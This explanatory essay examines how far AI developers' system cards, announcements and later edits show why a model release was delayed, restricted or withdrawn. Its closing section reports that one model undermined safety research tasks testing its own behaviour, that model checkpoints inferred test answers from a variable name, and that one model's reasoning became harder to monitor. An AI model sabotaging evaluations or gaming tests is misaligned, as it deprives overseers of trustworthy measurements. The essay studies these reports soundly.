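# How far AI developers' system cards and own accounts can show why a model release changed

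## What system cards are and what it means for a release to change

A system card is a published report in which an AI developer describes the tests it ran on a model, what they showed about the model's abilities and risks, and the safeguards it put in place before release. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, normally publish one with each major release. Google and some other developers call the same kind of document a model card.

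A developer may change a planned release by postponing the model, limiting it to some customers, adding safeguards or cancelling it, or may withdraw the model after launch. The public learns why mostly from the developer, through the system card, blog posts, interviews and spokespeople's statements. These are all self-reports by the company that made the decision, which also chose the tests, ran most of them and wrote up the results. Readers therefore have to ask which parts of the account someone else could check, though self-reporting is no reason to think an account false.

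### What a card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, runs to more than 200 pages. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser blocks, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to people and organisations it has vetted. The test results cover seven areas: the catastrophic risks named in Anthropic's safety policy, cyberattack skills, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model carries out long tasks with tools, alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend), the model's possible welfare, and general capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and brought in outside testers for some.

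The biology chapter, for example, reports a measurement, a judgment that Anthropic drew partly from it, and a decision. Anthropic had experts plan catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rate that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Participants generally used an earlier checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) without the usual safeguards. From this and other tests, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare specialists needed to make a new kind. It then kept the biological safeguards of the previous model, Fable 5. An outsider with access to the model could repeat the measurement, but nobody outside the company can repeat the decision.

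Researchers write technical reports, by contrast, to explain how they built a model and how well it performs, so that other researchers can learn from the method. System cards now include the performance figures but describe little of the method. The Fable 5.1 card, for example, has only a single page on training data and process.

A safety framework is a standing policy for all of a developer's models. It sets in advance which safeguards each test result requires. Its thresholds are the levels of dangerous capability that trigger those safeguards. For example, under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches "High" capability in a tracked area such as cybersecurity must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. Developers often revise these policies. Anthropic's *Responsible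 Scaling Policy* (2026) has gone through nine versions since September 2023, so a reader needs the version in force when the system card was published.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months, regardless of whether it has released a new model. Each report covers all its publicly deployed models together and must explain whether, and why, Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. A system card covers one release and records how the new model changes the assessment in the most recent risk report. The risk report may therefore contain more of the reasoning behind a decision than the card does, though months later and with redactions.

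### Who writes the card and who takes the decision

The developer's own staff write the card. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules deal more with who approves the release than with who approves the card's wording.

OpenAI staff first compile test results into an internal Capabilities Report and, if the model needs protections, describe the planned ones in a Safeguards Report. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI (2025) described as a cross-functional body that evaluates risk levels, thresholds and mitigations. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides whether to release the model. The board of directors can reverse that decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and may decide without its participation.

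At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk reports, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve them. The officer also approves relevant deployment decisions. The chief executive and the officer then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company. Since Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, the board and the trust must also approve the report if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that rival models pose similar risks anyway.

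In both companies, the people who know the test results best do not necessarily make the release decision. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for a deployment decision and any other decisive context, but it reserves the right to redact or summarise to protect intellectual property or safety. The promise applies only to major deployments, so it does not cover models that OpenAI decides not to deploy, which are the cases outsiders would most like explained.

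### Where cards came from

System cards grew out of a much smaller document, the model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018, presented at a conference the following year) that every released machine learning model should come with a record of one or two pages. They worried that existing documentation gave users very little information about how well a model worked, for whom, and where it might fail. Their two worked examples were a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. The proposed card has nine sections, which *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists. They cover the model and its purpose, the groups and conditions across which its performance may vary, the measures and test data behind the results, the results themselves, the training data, ethical questions, and warnings and advice for users.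 The format was meant for users choosing a tool, and none of its sections covers why the developer released the model when it did or what it had planned earlier.

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the grounds that risk arises from the whole chain of data, model and product, not from the model alone. OpenAI used the name early, for its 2022 document on the image generator DALL·E 2. The text preserved by the AI Incident Database opens with initial findings on risks and the mitigations OpenAI had adopted for a preview. A system card for GPT-4 followed in March 2023.

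By then cards had begun to connect findings with changes. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a trial of an early version of the model. Among more than 100,000 requests, the company counted about 3,500 images that contained public figures, some of whom users had not named. OpenAI says it responded by adding refusals in ChatGPT, extending a blocklist and filtering out such images after the model generates them.

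Governments then asked for this kind of reporting. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The sixth was on public reporting, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides it into capabilities, limitations, appropriate and inappropriate uses, safety evaluations, societal risks, and the adversarial testing used in deciding whether to deploy. At the Seoul summit in May 2024 a larger group of companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, with its Code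 of Practice, now impose reporting duties. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI documents its assessments in a formal model report and also publishes details in cards.

### Five ways a release can change

A release change is a departure from what the developer had planned or from what it had done with earlier models. Identifying one requires evidence of that plan or earlier practice.

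The simplest change to a release is a delay. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the release of a model whose weights anyone could download, saying the company needed time for more safety tests. OpenAI released the model in August.

Under restricted access, a developer releases a model to only some people. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure. It said at the time that it hoped to offer similar capabilities to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

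An added safeguard changes what a model will do for its users. When Anthropic released the next model of that class, it blocked tasks in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity in the general version, Claude Fable 5. It lifted the relevant blocks for a small number of trusted partners in a version called Claude Mythos 5.

Cancellation means that the developer gives up the release entirely, and the reason may have nothing to do with safety. In February 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would no longer ship its o3 model separately, because it wanted a simpler range of products. Two months later he changed his mind, and OpenAI released o3. A cancellation can therefore turn out to be a delay, and for some time people outside the company, and perhaps inside it, can't tell which it is.

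A release can be withdrawn after launch. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, following an export-control directive from the US government, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, a third-party archive of the system card.

### Finding, stated reason and cause

People who discuss these episodes often conflate three questions: whether the release changed, whether the test findings existed, and whether those findings caused the change. A finding is a test result, a stated reason is the developer's explanation for the change, and a cause is a factor without which the release would have gone differently. The developer may cite a finding as its reason, and that finding may also be the cause, but each claim needs its own evidence.

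Anthropic had sold its earlier Claude models to the general public but gave Mythos Preview only to a chosen group, so the release did change. Outsiders with access could test whether the model had dangerous hacking skills. But whether those skills caused the restriction depends on what Anthropic would have done with an equally advanced model that was poor at hacking. It might have sold that model to everyone, as its stated reason implies, or still limited access if the model was very expensive to run. Hacking risk and running costs could both have influenced the decision, and a cybersecurity score can't show how much each one mattered.

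A card can therefore be accurate about the findings and still be incomplete or mistaken about why a release changed. Sometimes this is only because the card was written before the change. Anthropic wrote the Fable 5 card for the launch, and the card stayed online after the company suspended access. Even if every test result in it is correct, a reader would have to look elsewhere for the government directive.

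Developers also give several reasons at once. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed new urgency in its safeguards work to a security incident, preliminary test evidence about its Astra model and rapid progress in its own research. All three reasons may be true even if no single one was necessary to create that urgency.

A subtler error is to assume that a developer applied a safeguard because a rule required it. This is easy to do when the threshold, the test and the safeguard appear in the same chapter. Anthropic's framework prescribes wider biological protections for a model that could replace the scarce experts needed for new weapons. The company determined that Mythos 5.1 did not cross that threshold but "opted" to apply the expanded safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5, citing the model's advanced abilities in the field. The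 framework may still have mattered, since it gave the company a reason to run the tests and a set of protections to use, but that is a weaker claim and needs different evidence.

A sincere account can still be wrong. Executives may believe that a test result decided the matter when they would have reached the same decision without it, and whoever drafts the card may simply repeat that belief. But the fact that a company gains from looking careful doesn't show that its stated reason is false. OpenAI's account of DALL·E 3 is fairly persuasive because the change closely matches the test result. The trial turned up images of public figures, and the company then added a filter for such images. General caution or a wish to wait for a better moment would not explain that filter nearly as well.

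### Why the difference matters

Claims that a law or a safety framework changed a developer's conduct usually rest on these same documents. Wang and colleagues ran into the limits of such evidence when they scored 16 companies on the White House commitments, using only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. They turned the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and the average was 53 percent. A company that would have tested its models anyway earns the same point as one that started because of the pledge, so the scores measure how much a company has documented rather than how much it changed. A low score is also ambiguous, since a company may keep a promise and publish nothing about it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, and in particular whether they would have acted differently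 without it.

The same gap exists in more consequential claims. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Supporters of safety frameworks can fairly cite those releases, but the frameworks deserve credit only if the companies would otherwise have released the models with weaker protections, and the test results alone cannot show that. A legislator who doesn't check this may copy a rule that changed nothing, or may assume that companies act only out of commercial interest and reject a rule that worked.

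## Dating the decision: late, missing and edited cards

A test result can have caused a decision only if the people who took the decision already had the result. Before asking whether a stated reason is true, a reader should therefore put the events in order. That means writing down:

- the developer's earlier plan or usual practice, and when it made that plan known;
- the change from that plan;
- the date of each test, and the version of the model that the testers used;
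- the date of the decision;
- the date on which people outside the company could first use the model;
- the date of the card, and of every later version of it.

Release dates and card dates are usually easy to find, but developers often leave out the dates of tests and decisions. Readers can sometimes still work out which came first from the earliest or latest date each could have happened. If a company announces a delay on June 10, it must have decided on the delay by then. If its testers used a version of the model finished on June 15, their results can't have been the reason for the delay.

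The reader also needs archived copies, because developers replace cards without changing the web address. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, links to two archived copies of a Google card. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, saved both from the same address, on April 17 and May 2, 2025. Between those dates, Google replaced a short card with a much longer one, so a reader given only the address couldn't tell which card a writer had cited. An archived copy shows that a text existed by a certain time, but not when it first appeared or what happened between copies.

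### What a late card leaves open

Suppose a company releases a model on the first of the month and publishes its card on the twenty-second, with a table of hacking scores. The table would look the same whether the testers finished a week before the release or a week after it. The company may also state in the card that all the testing was finished before the release. That may well be true, but staff wrote it after the release, perhaps in answer to critics, so it needs support from another source.

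The best evidence for why a release changed is a dated statement from before the release. When Google announced an experimental reasoning mode called Deep Think in *Gemini 2.5*, for example, it wrote that it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations" and to consult safety experts. Google had not yet released the mode, so it cannot have made up the reason afterwards, though it may have had other reasons for waiting.

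Model version names can rule out some tests as influences on the decision, since a test on a version that did not exist at the time cannot have affected it, but tests on the released version could have come before or after. Outside testers can say when they received access. A safeguard that fits a particular finding and was already working on release day also suggests that the company had the finding by then. OpenAI's filter for images of public figures in DALL·E 3 would be evidence of this kind.

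A late system card doesn't prove that the testing was late. A company may finish its tests on time and then spend weeks writing the card, putting it through legal review or removing dangerous detail.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, date by date

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card and published the documentation in stages over the next three months. The release went ahead, so there is no release delay to explain, but outsiders can check most of the dates on Google's own pages, and journalists asked about the rest at the time.

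Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, released an "experimental" version of the model on March 25 (Kavukcuoglu, 2025, *Gemini 2.5*). Developers could use it in Google AI Studio, and Gemini Advanced subscribers could use it in the Gemini app. Within days Google had opened it to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, according to the magazine TIME.

The first card followed on April 16, 22 days after the release. Fortune gave its length as six pages and TIME as eight; the file has a cover and seven numbered pages. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) mostly covers the model's design, uses and scores on standard benchmarks. The safety results consist of five automated comparisons with an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a short passage on tests by staff outside the development team. Google wrote that it had run a range of evaluations "prior to release", including tests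 under its Frontier Safety Framework, which look for dangerous abilities such as helping to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It gave no results from those tests and promised a report on dangerous capabilities soon.

The missing results appeared on April 28, when Google expanded the card to 17 pages. They remain in the May 9 version, which Google updated to cover a newer preview of the model. Google had found that the March model reached none of its critical capability levels, the points at which Google thinks a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without added protections. But the model passed an alert threshold for assistance with cyberattacks. Google sets these thresholds well below the critical levels as an early warning. In response, it planned to test more often and speed up its protective measures.

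Google told developers on June 17 that the model was stable and generally available (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025, *Gemini 2.5*). Google's *We’re expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models* announced the same stable versions and referred readers to a fuller technical report.

On August 29, PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 members of the UK Parliament accused Google DeepMind of breaking its international safety commitments. The letter (PauseAI, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2025) now lists 63. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and to say which government bodies and other outsiders tested each model and when. Nolan (2025) reported these demands for Fortune in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

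The press coverage of this case is good, but it shows why dates need checking at the source. TIME and Nolan both date the summit where Google made its commitments to February 2024, but it took place in May. Nolan also wrote that a longer report seemed to have appeared in late June, months after the full version of the model was released. Nolan may have meant a later update of the card, which Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, dates to June 27, only ten days after the full version's release.

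### Google's replies and the meaning of "preview"

Asked about the missing card on April 2, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before releasing it. The spokesperson mentioned development tests and "assurance evaluations", which staff outside the development team carry out to inform release decisions, and said that more safety information and model cards were "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) noted in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that no card had appeared and that Google had not answered their questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

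On April 3 Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that Google had not published the card because the release was "experimental". She said Google makes such releases in a limited way to collect feedback and improve the model before a production launch, and that it would publish the card at that launch. She added that Google had already run safety tests.

Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported on April 17, in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, that after the card came out Google rejected as "inaccurate" any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments. Google said it would publish a more detailed technical report when it made the final version fully available, and would publish such a report once per model family.

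In August a Google spokesperson said that the company stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson said that Google's models went through "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute (the British government's body for testing advanced AI) and other third parties, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but that the institute had received it only after the March 25 release.

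That last answer changes how one should read the general statement. Readers would probably take "our development process" to mean that the institute checked the model before its public release. Google can fairly reply that it went on developing Gemini 2.5 Pro until June, so a test in April or May was still part of development. The wording allows both readings, and only the date of access shows whether the checks came before release.

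Google's distinction between preview and final versions has some merit. Google replaced the March version on May 6 and again on June 5, so a full report on each would have been out of date within about six weeks. Developers also learn from early users. But the harm a model can do depends on its abilities and on who can use it, whatever the company calls it, and Google had given this one to all its free users. The first card came 22 days late if the release date is March 25, or 62 days early if only the stable version of June 17 counts as a release.

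The labels are unreliable in any case. The April card's "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" is the experimental model that people had been using since March 25, although the name suggests a successor. Google renamed it "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" in a footnote to the May version, and the benchmark notes in both versions give the identifier of the March release. "Prior to release" is therefore harder to interpret, since Google could have meant the experimental release in March or the preview that followed.

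### Late evaluation and late publication

A late card may mean that the company tested the model on time and was slow to publish, or that it released the model before testing it and so decided without the evidence. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, raised both possibilities when the first card came out. The lack of key results suggested to him that Google had released the model before finishing its safety testing and still hadn't finished. But he said Google might have completed the tests and adopted a policy of holding back results until every user had the model.

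Late publication is the better explanation for the internal development and assurance tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, though not for all of the model's tests. Google said on April 2, two weeks before it published the card, that it had done these tests before the release, and it repeated the claim in the card. No outsider has confirmed the claim, but it is specific, and an employee could have contradicted it.

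The outside tests came too late to influence the March decision. In its technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, Google says it gave outside groups several weeks with the May 6 preview, which appeared six weeks after the public release. The groups could turn the safety filters down or off, and they examined the model for hacking, weapons, deceptive behaviour and harms to society. Their results could have influenced the stable release in June, although the groups did not test the final version. The UK institute also got access after the March release, but Google hasn't said how long after. Publishing the card earlier would not have helped, because there were no outside results to include. It is possible that an outsider tried the model before March 25 and Google didn't mention it, but Google had good reason to mention it by August.

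The dangerous-capability tests are the hardest to date, and they matter most because they set off the cyberattack alert. The April card implies that Google ran them before the release, but Google's explanation of its rules would also allow it to run them afterward. Google says the alert thresholds are low enough that if one model stays below them, it can assume no model developed before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical levels. In the May version, it added that tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach those levels. By that reasoning, Google could have released Gemini 2.5 Pro first and run the full set of tests later. It used similar reasoning for the May 6 preview, repeating only some of the hacking tests and relying on the March model's results for everything else.

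Google may have known about the cyberattack alert on March 25 and released the model anyway, which would have been consistent with its framework because the model was still below the critical level. Or it may have found out in April, when people all over the world were already using the model. The card gives the result without a date. Including the date the testers finished would settle the matter without revealing trade secrets or compromising security.

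### Has the lateness continued?

Other developers released models without timely cards in 2025. In February, OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. It said it had tested the tool rigorously, but published the safety report 22 days later, by TIME's count. In April, it released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a safety report because this was "not a frontier model"; OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, beat it on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published a safety evaluation. OpenAI had found GPT-4o's risks low enough to release it, but without a new report outsiders could not tell whether the same was true of GPT-4.1. This dispute is about which models need a card rather than when cards should be published.

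TIME also reported in late August that xAI had not yet released a safety report for Grok 4, which came out in July. A missing card is harder to verify than a publication date, because a company can post a card without announcing it.

The evidence for 2026 is thinner. Google DeepMind's index gives the date of each card's latest update, not the date it was first published. It lists the Gemini 2.5 Pro card under June 27, 2025, more than ten weeks after Google first published it. The index can still show that a card was not late, because Google must have published the card by the date of its last update. The entry for Gemini 3.5 Flash is dated May 19, 2026. Google presented the Gemini 3.5 models at its I/O developer conference, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Tulsee Doshi says AI’s next phase depends on user trust* (2026), and the conference took place that week. The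 card was therefore at most a few days late, and probably not late at all.

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its safety overview for the model has the same date in a copy of OpenAI's website saved by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' published documents.

| Model and document | Release | Card or report | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | February 2025 | Three weeks later | 22 |
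| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first card | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, dangerous-capability results | March 25, 2025 | April 28, 2025 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, technical report | March 25, 2025 | June 17, 2025 | 84 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned | No report |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | None by late August, according to TIME | Four weeks or more |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Week of May 19, 2026 | May 19, 2026 or earlier | A few at most |
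| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | September 3, 2026 (safety overview) | 0 |

All the long gaps are from 2025, which is some evidence of improvement. New legal duties to publish may have contributed, but two releases are far too few to establish a trend, and both come from large companies whose launches attract a lot of attention. A firmer answer could come from comparing the date of the developer's own announcement with the earliest archived copy of the card for every major release of 2026.

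A card published on release day shows that the results existed by then, but the company may have made its decision days or weeks earlier. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Fortune that the model version, settings and grading method are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. Some of the figures in such a card may therefore be newer than the decision they seem to support.

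### Edits after publication

Developers also change documents after publishing them, and most of these changes mean nothing. In September 2026, ConductAtlas recorded a change to OpenAI's web page for the GPT-5 system card. A link to an article about a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had dropped off the "keep reading" list at the foot of the page because OpenAI had published two new articles on September 6. The passage on biological risk stayed the same, and ConductAtlas rated the change as low in severity. However, ConductAtlas's summary opens with the removal of the reference to the Hugging Face article, and someone who read only that might suspect OpenAI of hiding an embarrassment.

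A reader can judge an edit by comparing the two stored copies and checking what the changed words are about. An edit is substantive if it alters which version of the model the company tested, how or when it ran a test, who ran it, what the result was, whether the model crossed a threshold, or which safeguards apply. Changes to links, layout or the order of rows rarely matter. The reader can then check whether the developer marked the change and gave a reason. Kavukcuoglu's announcement of Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, has a note that Google updated it on March 26 with new results from a test of how well the model handles long documents.

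Google marked some of its substantive edits to the same model's card but left at least one unmarked. Between the versions of April 16 and May 9, it changed several of the March model's safety scores, all of which compare the model with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The reported drop in rule-breaking answers to written requests grew from 3.6 percentage points to 7.0, which makes the model look safer. For requests that included an image, the drop shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8. The gain in following instructions while staying safe fell from 12.6 points to 4.3. Google explained that it had improved its tests and that readers should not compare the new scores with those in earlier cards. It also said it had corrected its figures on AI research skills, using the method of METR, an independent evaluator.

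These corrections are reasonable, and the May scores may well be more accurate, but the April scores are a better guide for dating a decision. Whoever approved the release in March cannot have relied on a measurement Google had not yet made. If they looked at image requests at all, they probably saw something like the 4.2-point improvement, and the later figure of 0.8 is not evidence of how careful they were.

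By May 9, Google had also removed the words "prior to release" without marking the change, and the new sentence says only that Google had conducted the evaluations. An editor may have cut the words because the card now covered two versions with different release dates. The cut is not good evidence that the evaluations came after release, especially as Google had made the same "prior to release" claim to Fortune in April and never withdrew it. The May card still implies that the assurance evaluations came first, because it says that a Google council drew on them when it made release decisions. But someone who read only the May card would not know that the April card had listed the dangerous-capability tests among the evaluations held "prior to release".

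OpenAI changed the figures in its GPT-6 Astra announcement much faster. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared the Internet Archive's copies from September 3. OpenAI first published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it, and published it again later that afternoon. In the copies from 2:23 to 3:11 p.m., Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) is 4.2 percent, but in the 5:20 copy it is 2 percent. OpenAI had restored the 4.2 percent figure by the next evening.

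Scores for other models changed too. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, Astra stayed at 97.6 percent, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8 to 78 and then rose to 83. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 83 to 80.5 and back to 83 on the same problems. On a hacking test, Sol's score rose from 5.5 to 11.5 percent. OpenAI later said it was looking into restoring the lower number, because the higher one came from a setting that customers could not buy.

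OpenAI's explanation was that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the particular run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. OpenAI changed its account of why it had withdrawn the post. It first told Fortune that there had been a bug in its publishing system, then that there had been an internet outage, and finally that it could not disclose the reason but that it had nothing to do with the figures.

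Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, suspected that the explanation might be less innocent. Companies can rerun a test under other conditions and keep the best score, which they said takes little time and helps with marketing. They also complained that OpenAI's system card gave hardly any detail about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Chen found the late changes unsurprising.

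The edits do not fit a simple plan to flatter Astra. They raised two Anthropic models' scores on a medical test by between one and two points, and they raised Sol's hacking score, which made Astra's advance over it look smaller. The most flattering change, the halved hallucination rate, lasted a day or so at most. But Fable 5.1's score fell by nearly ten points, which ordinary variation of a few points does not explain, particularly as companies usually copy rivals' scores from published leaderboards rather than run the tests themselves. A switch to a different setting or source might explain the fall, but OpenAI gave no explanation for that particular figure.

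Chen wants developers to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. That note would be more useful for dating a decision if it also gave the date of each test run. The copies stored on September 3 show when OpenAI changed the hallucination rate on its website, but not when its researchers measured each rate or which one Astra's approvers had seen.

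## Reading the card: the reasons it gives and what it leaves out

Once the dates are in order, a reader can turn to what the developer wrote about the decision itself. Developers rarely put this in one place. The threshold may be in a chapter on dangerous capabilities and the safeguard in a chapter on the product, with half a sentence somewhere between them on who approved the release. It helps to go through the card looking for five items:

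- the threshold that the developer invokes;
- the test result that, according to the developer, meets the threshold or falls short of it;
- the safeguard that followed;
- the people who took the decision;
- the alternatives they considered, such as waiting, releasing the model to fewer people or not releasing it at all.

To judge what caused a change in a release, readers most need to know what alternatives the developer had considered. If a developer writes that it had planned to sell a model to everyone, but a test result persuaded it to sell only to vetted customers, readers know what the developer says the result changed. If it gives only a threshold, a result and a safeguard, readers can see that these are consistent with each other, but not what the developer would have done had the result been different.

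### Three passages, item by item

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives one of the fuller accounts. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

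The most direct evidence came from OpenAI's own security experts, who had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel and were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the commercial version's protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke into the kernel within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside company that tests models for hacking ability, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

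The card gives a threshold and a result, but OpenAI had to judge whether the result met the threshold. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many", and Irregular's finding could have supported a lower rating. OpenAI published that finding anyway and chose the stricter rating.

The card describes safeguards that include a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation, stricter refusals for accounts that look risky, and a programme that gives vetted defenders more access. OpenAI writes that an internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch, but it gives no names or date. The cybersecurity and safeguards chapters don't describe any alternative to that launch. OpenAI held back some of Astra's abilities from ordinary users, but a reader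 can't tell whether anyone proposed holding back the whole model.

Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains the decision to release the model in two forms more fully in its biology chapter than in the opening of its summary. In the opening, Anthropic appeals to precedent, writing that it is releasing the model in two forms "as with previous models in this class". In the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had given the model's "powerful capabilities" as the reason. Neither opening names a threshold or a test, and both identify the decision-maker only as "we". The biology chapter of the September card gives the threshold, the result and the safeguard. It also hints that Anthropic had an alternative, since the wider protections were its own choice.

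When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that models of this class had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks". "Threshold" may have only its everyday meaning here, since Anthropic doesn't tie it to any level in its safety policy.

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. According to the summary in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google disclosed that the model had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical capability level, and that mitigations remained active. The summary gives no scores and mentions safeguards only in general terms. Google publishes some of this detail separately. For the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind published a report on the risk assessment it had carried out under its safety framework.

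Google DeepMind (2025) has also said that these assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The summary of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card doesn't identify who makes those determinations, whereas Google's May 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did mention a council that made release decisions. In April 2026 Google added a new kind of level to the framework, the tracked capability level, in certain domains, so a card from February can't be expected to include it.

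| Item | OpenAI: Astra, cybersecurity and safeguards chapters | Anthropic: Fable 5.1, opening of the summary | Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro, cybersecurity finding as summarised by ConductAtlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Yes, with its definition | No | Yes |
| Result | Yes, in detail | No | Outcome only, no scores |
| Safeguard | Yes, in detail | Yes, in outline | Mentioned, not described |
| Who decided | Leadership, after advice from a group | "We" | No |
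| Alternatives | No | No | No |

The table compares two long chapters with a paragraph and a third party's summary, so it doesn't rank the companies. But none of the passages gives the alternatives, which a reader needs most when a release has changed.

### What developers leave out

Unfavourable results are the most obvious thing for a developer to leave out or make hard to notice. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its summary, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, which means working against attempts to test its own behaviour. The model had also become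 worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its inputs and at handling self-harm risks.

Anthropic had published all of this, but the reviewers complained that it had done so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considered the problem common to the industry. They also credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors in some areas, such as comparisons with rival models. A reader who wants to know why a release changed therefore needs the chapters as well as the summary. Some summaries are franker than others. For example, OpenAI listed among its seven main safety points about Astra that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

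Tests that nobody ran are much harder to notice unless the developer mentions them. OpenAI reports that the UK institute couldn't complete its tests of how Astra might evade monitoring while working with tools, and that the institute had little time. It also lists three hacking tests that it has retired, two of them because models now score close to the maximum. It retired two biology tests as well, but reported their results one last time and explained what was wrong with them. In one, some interim versions of the model had inferred the number of right answers from a variable whose name included "single_true". Readers can look for gaps that the developer hasn't mentioned by checking which tests in the previous card are missing from the new one.

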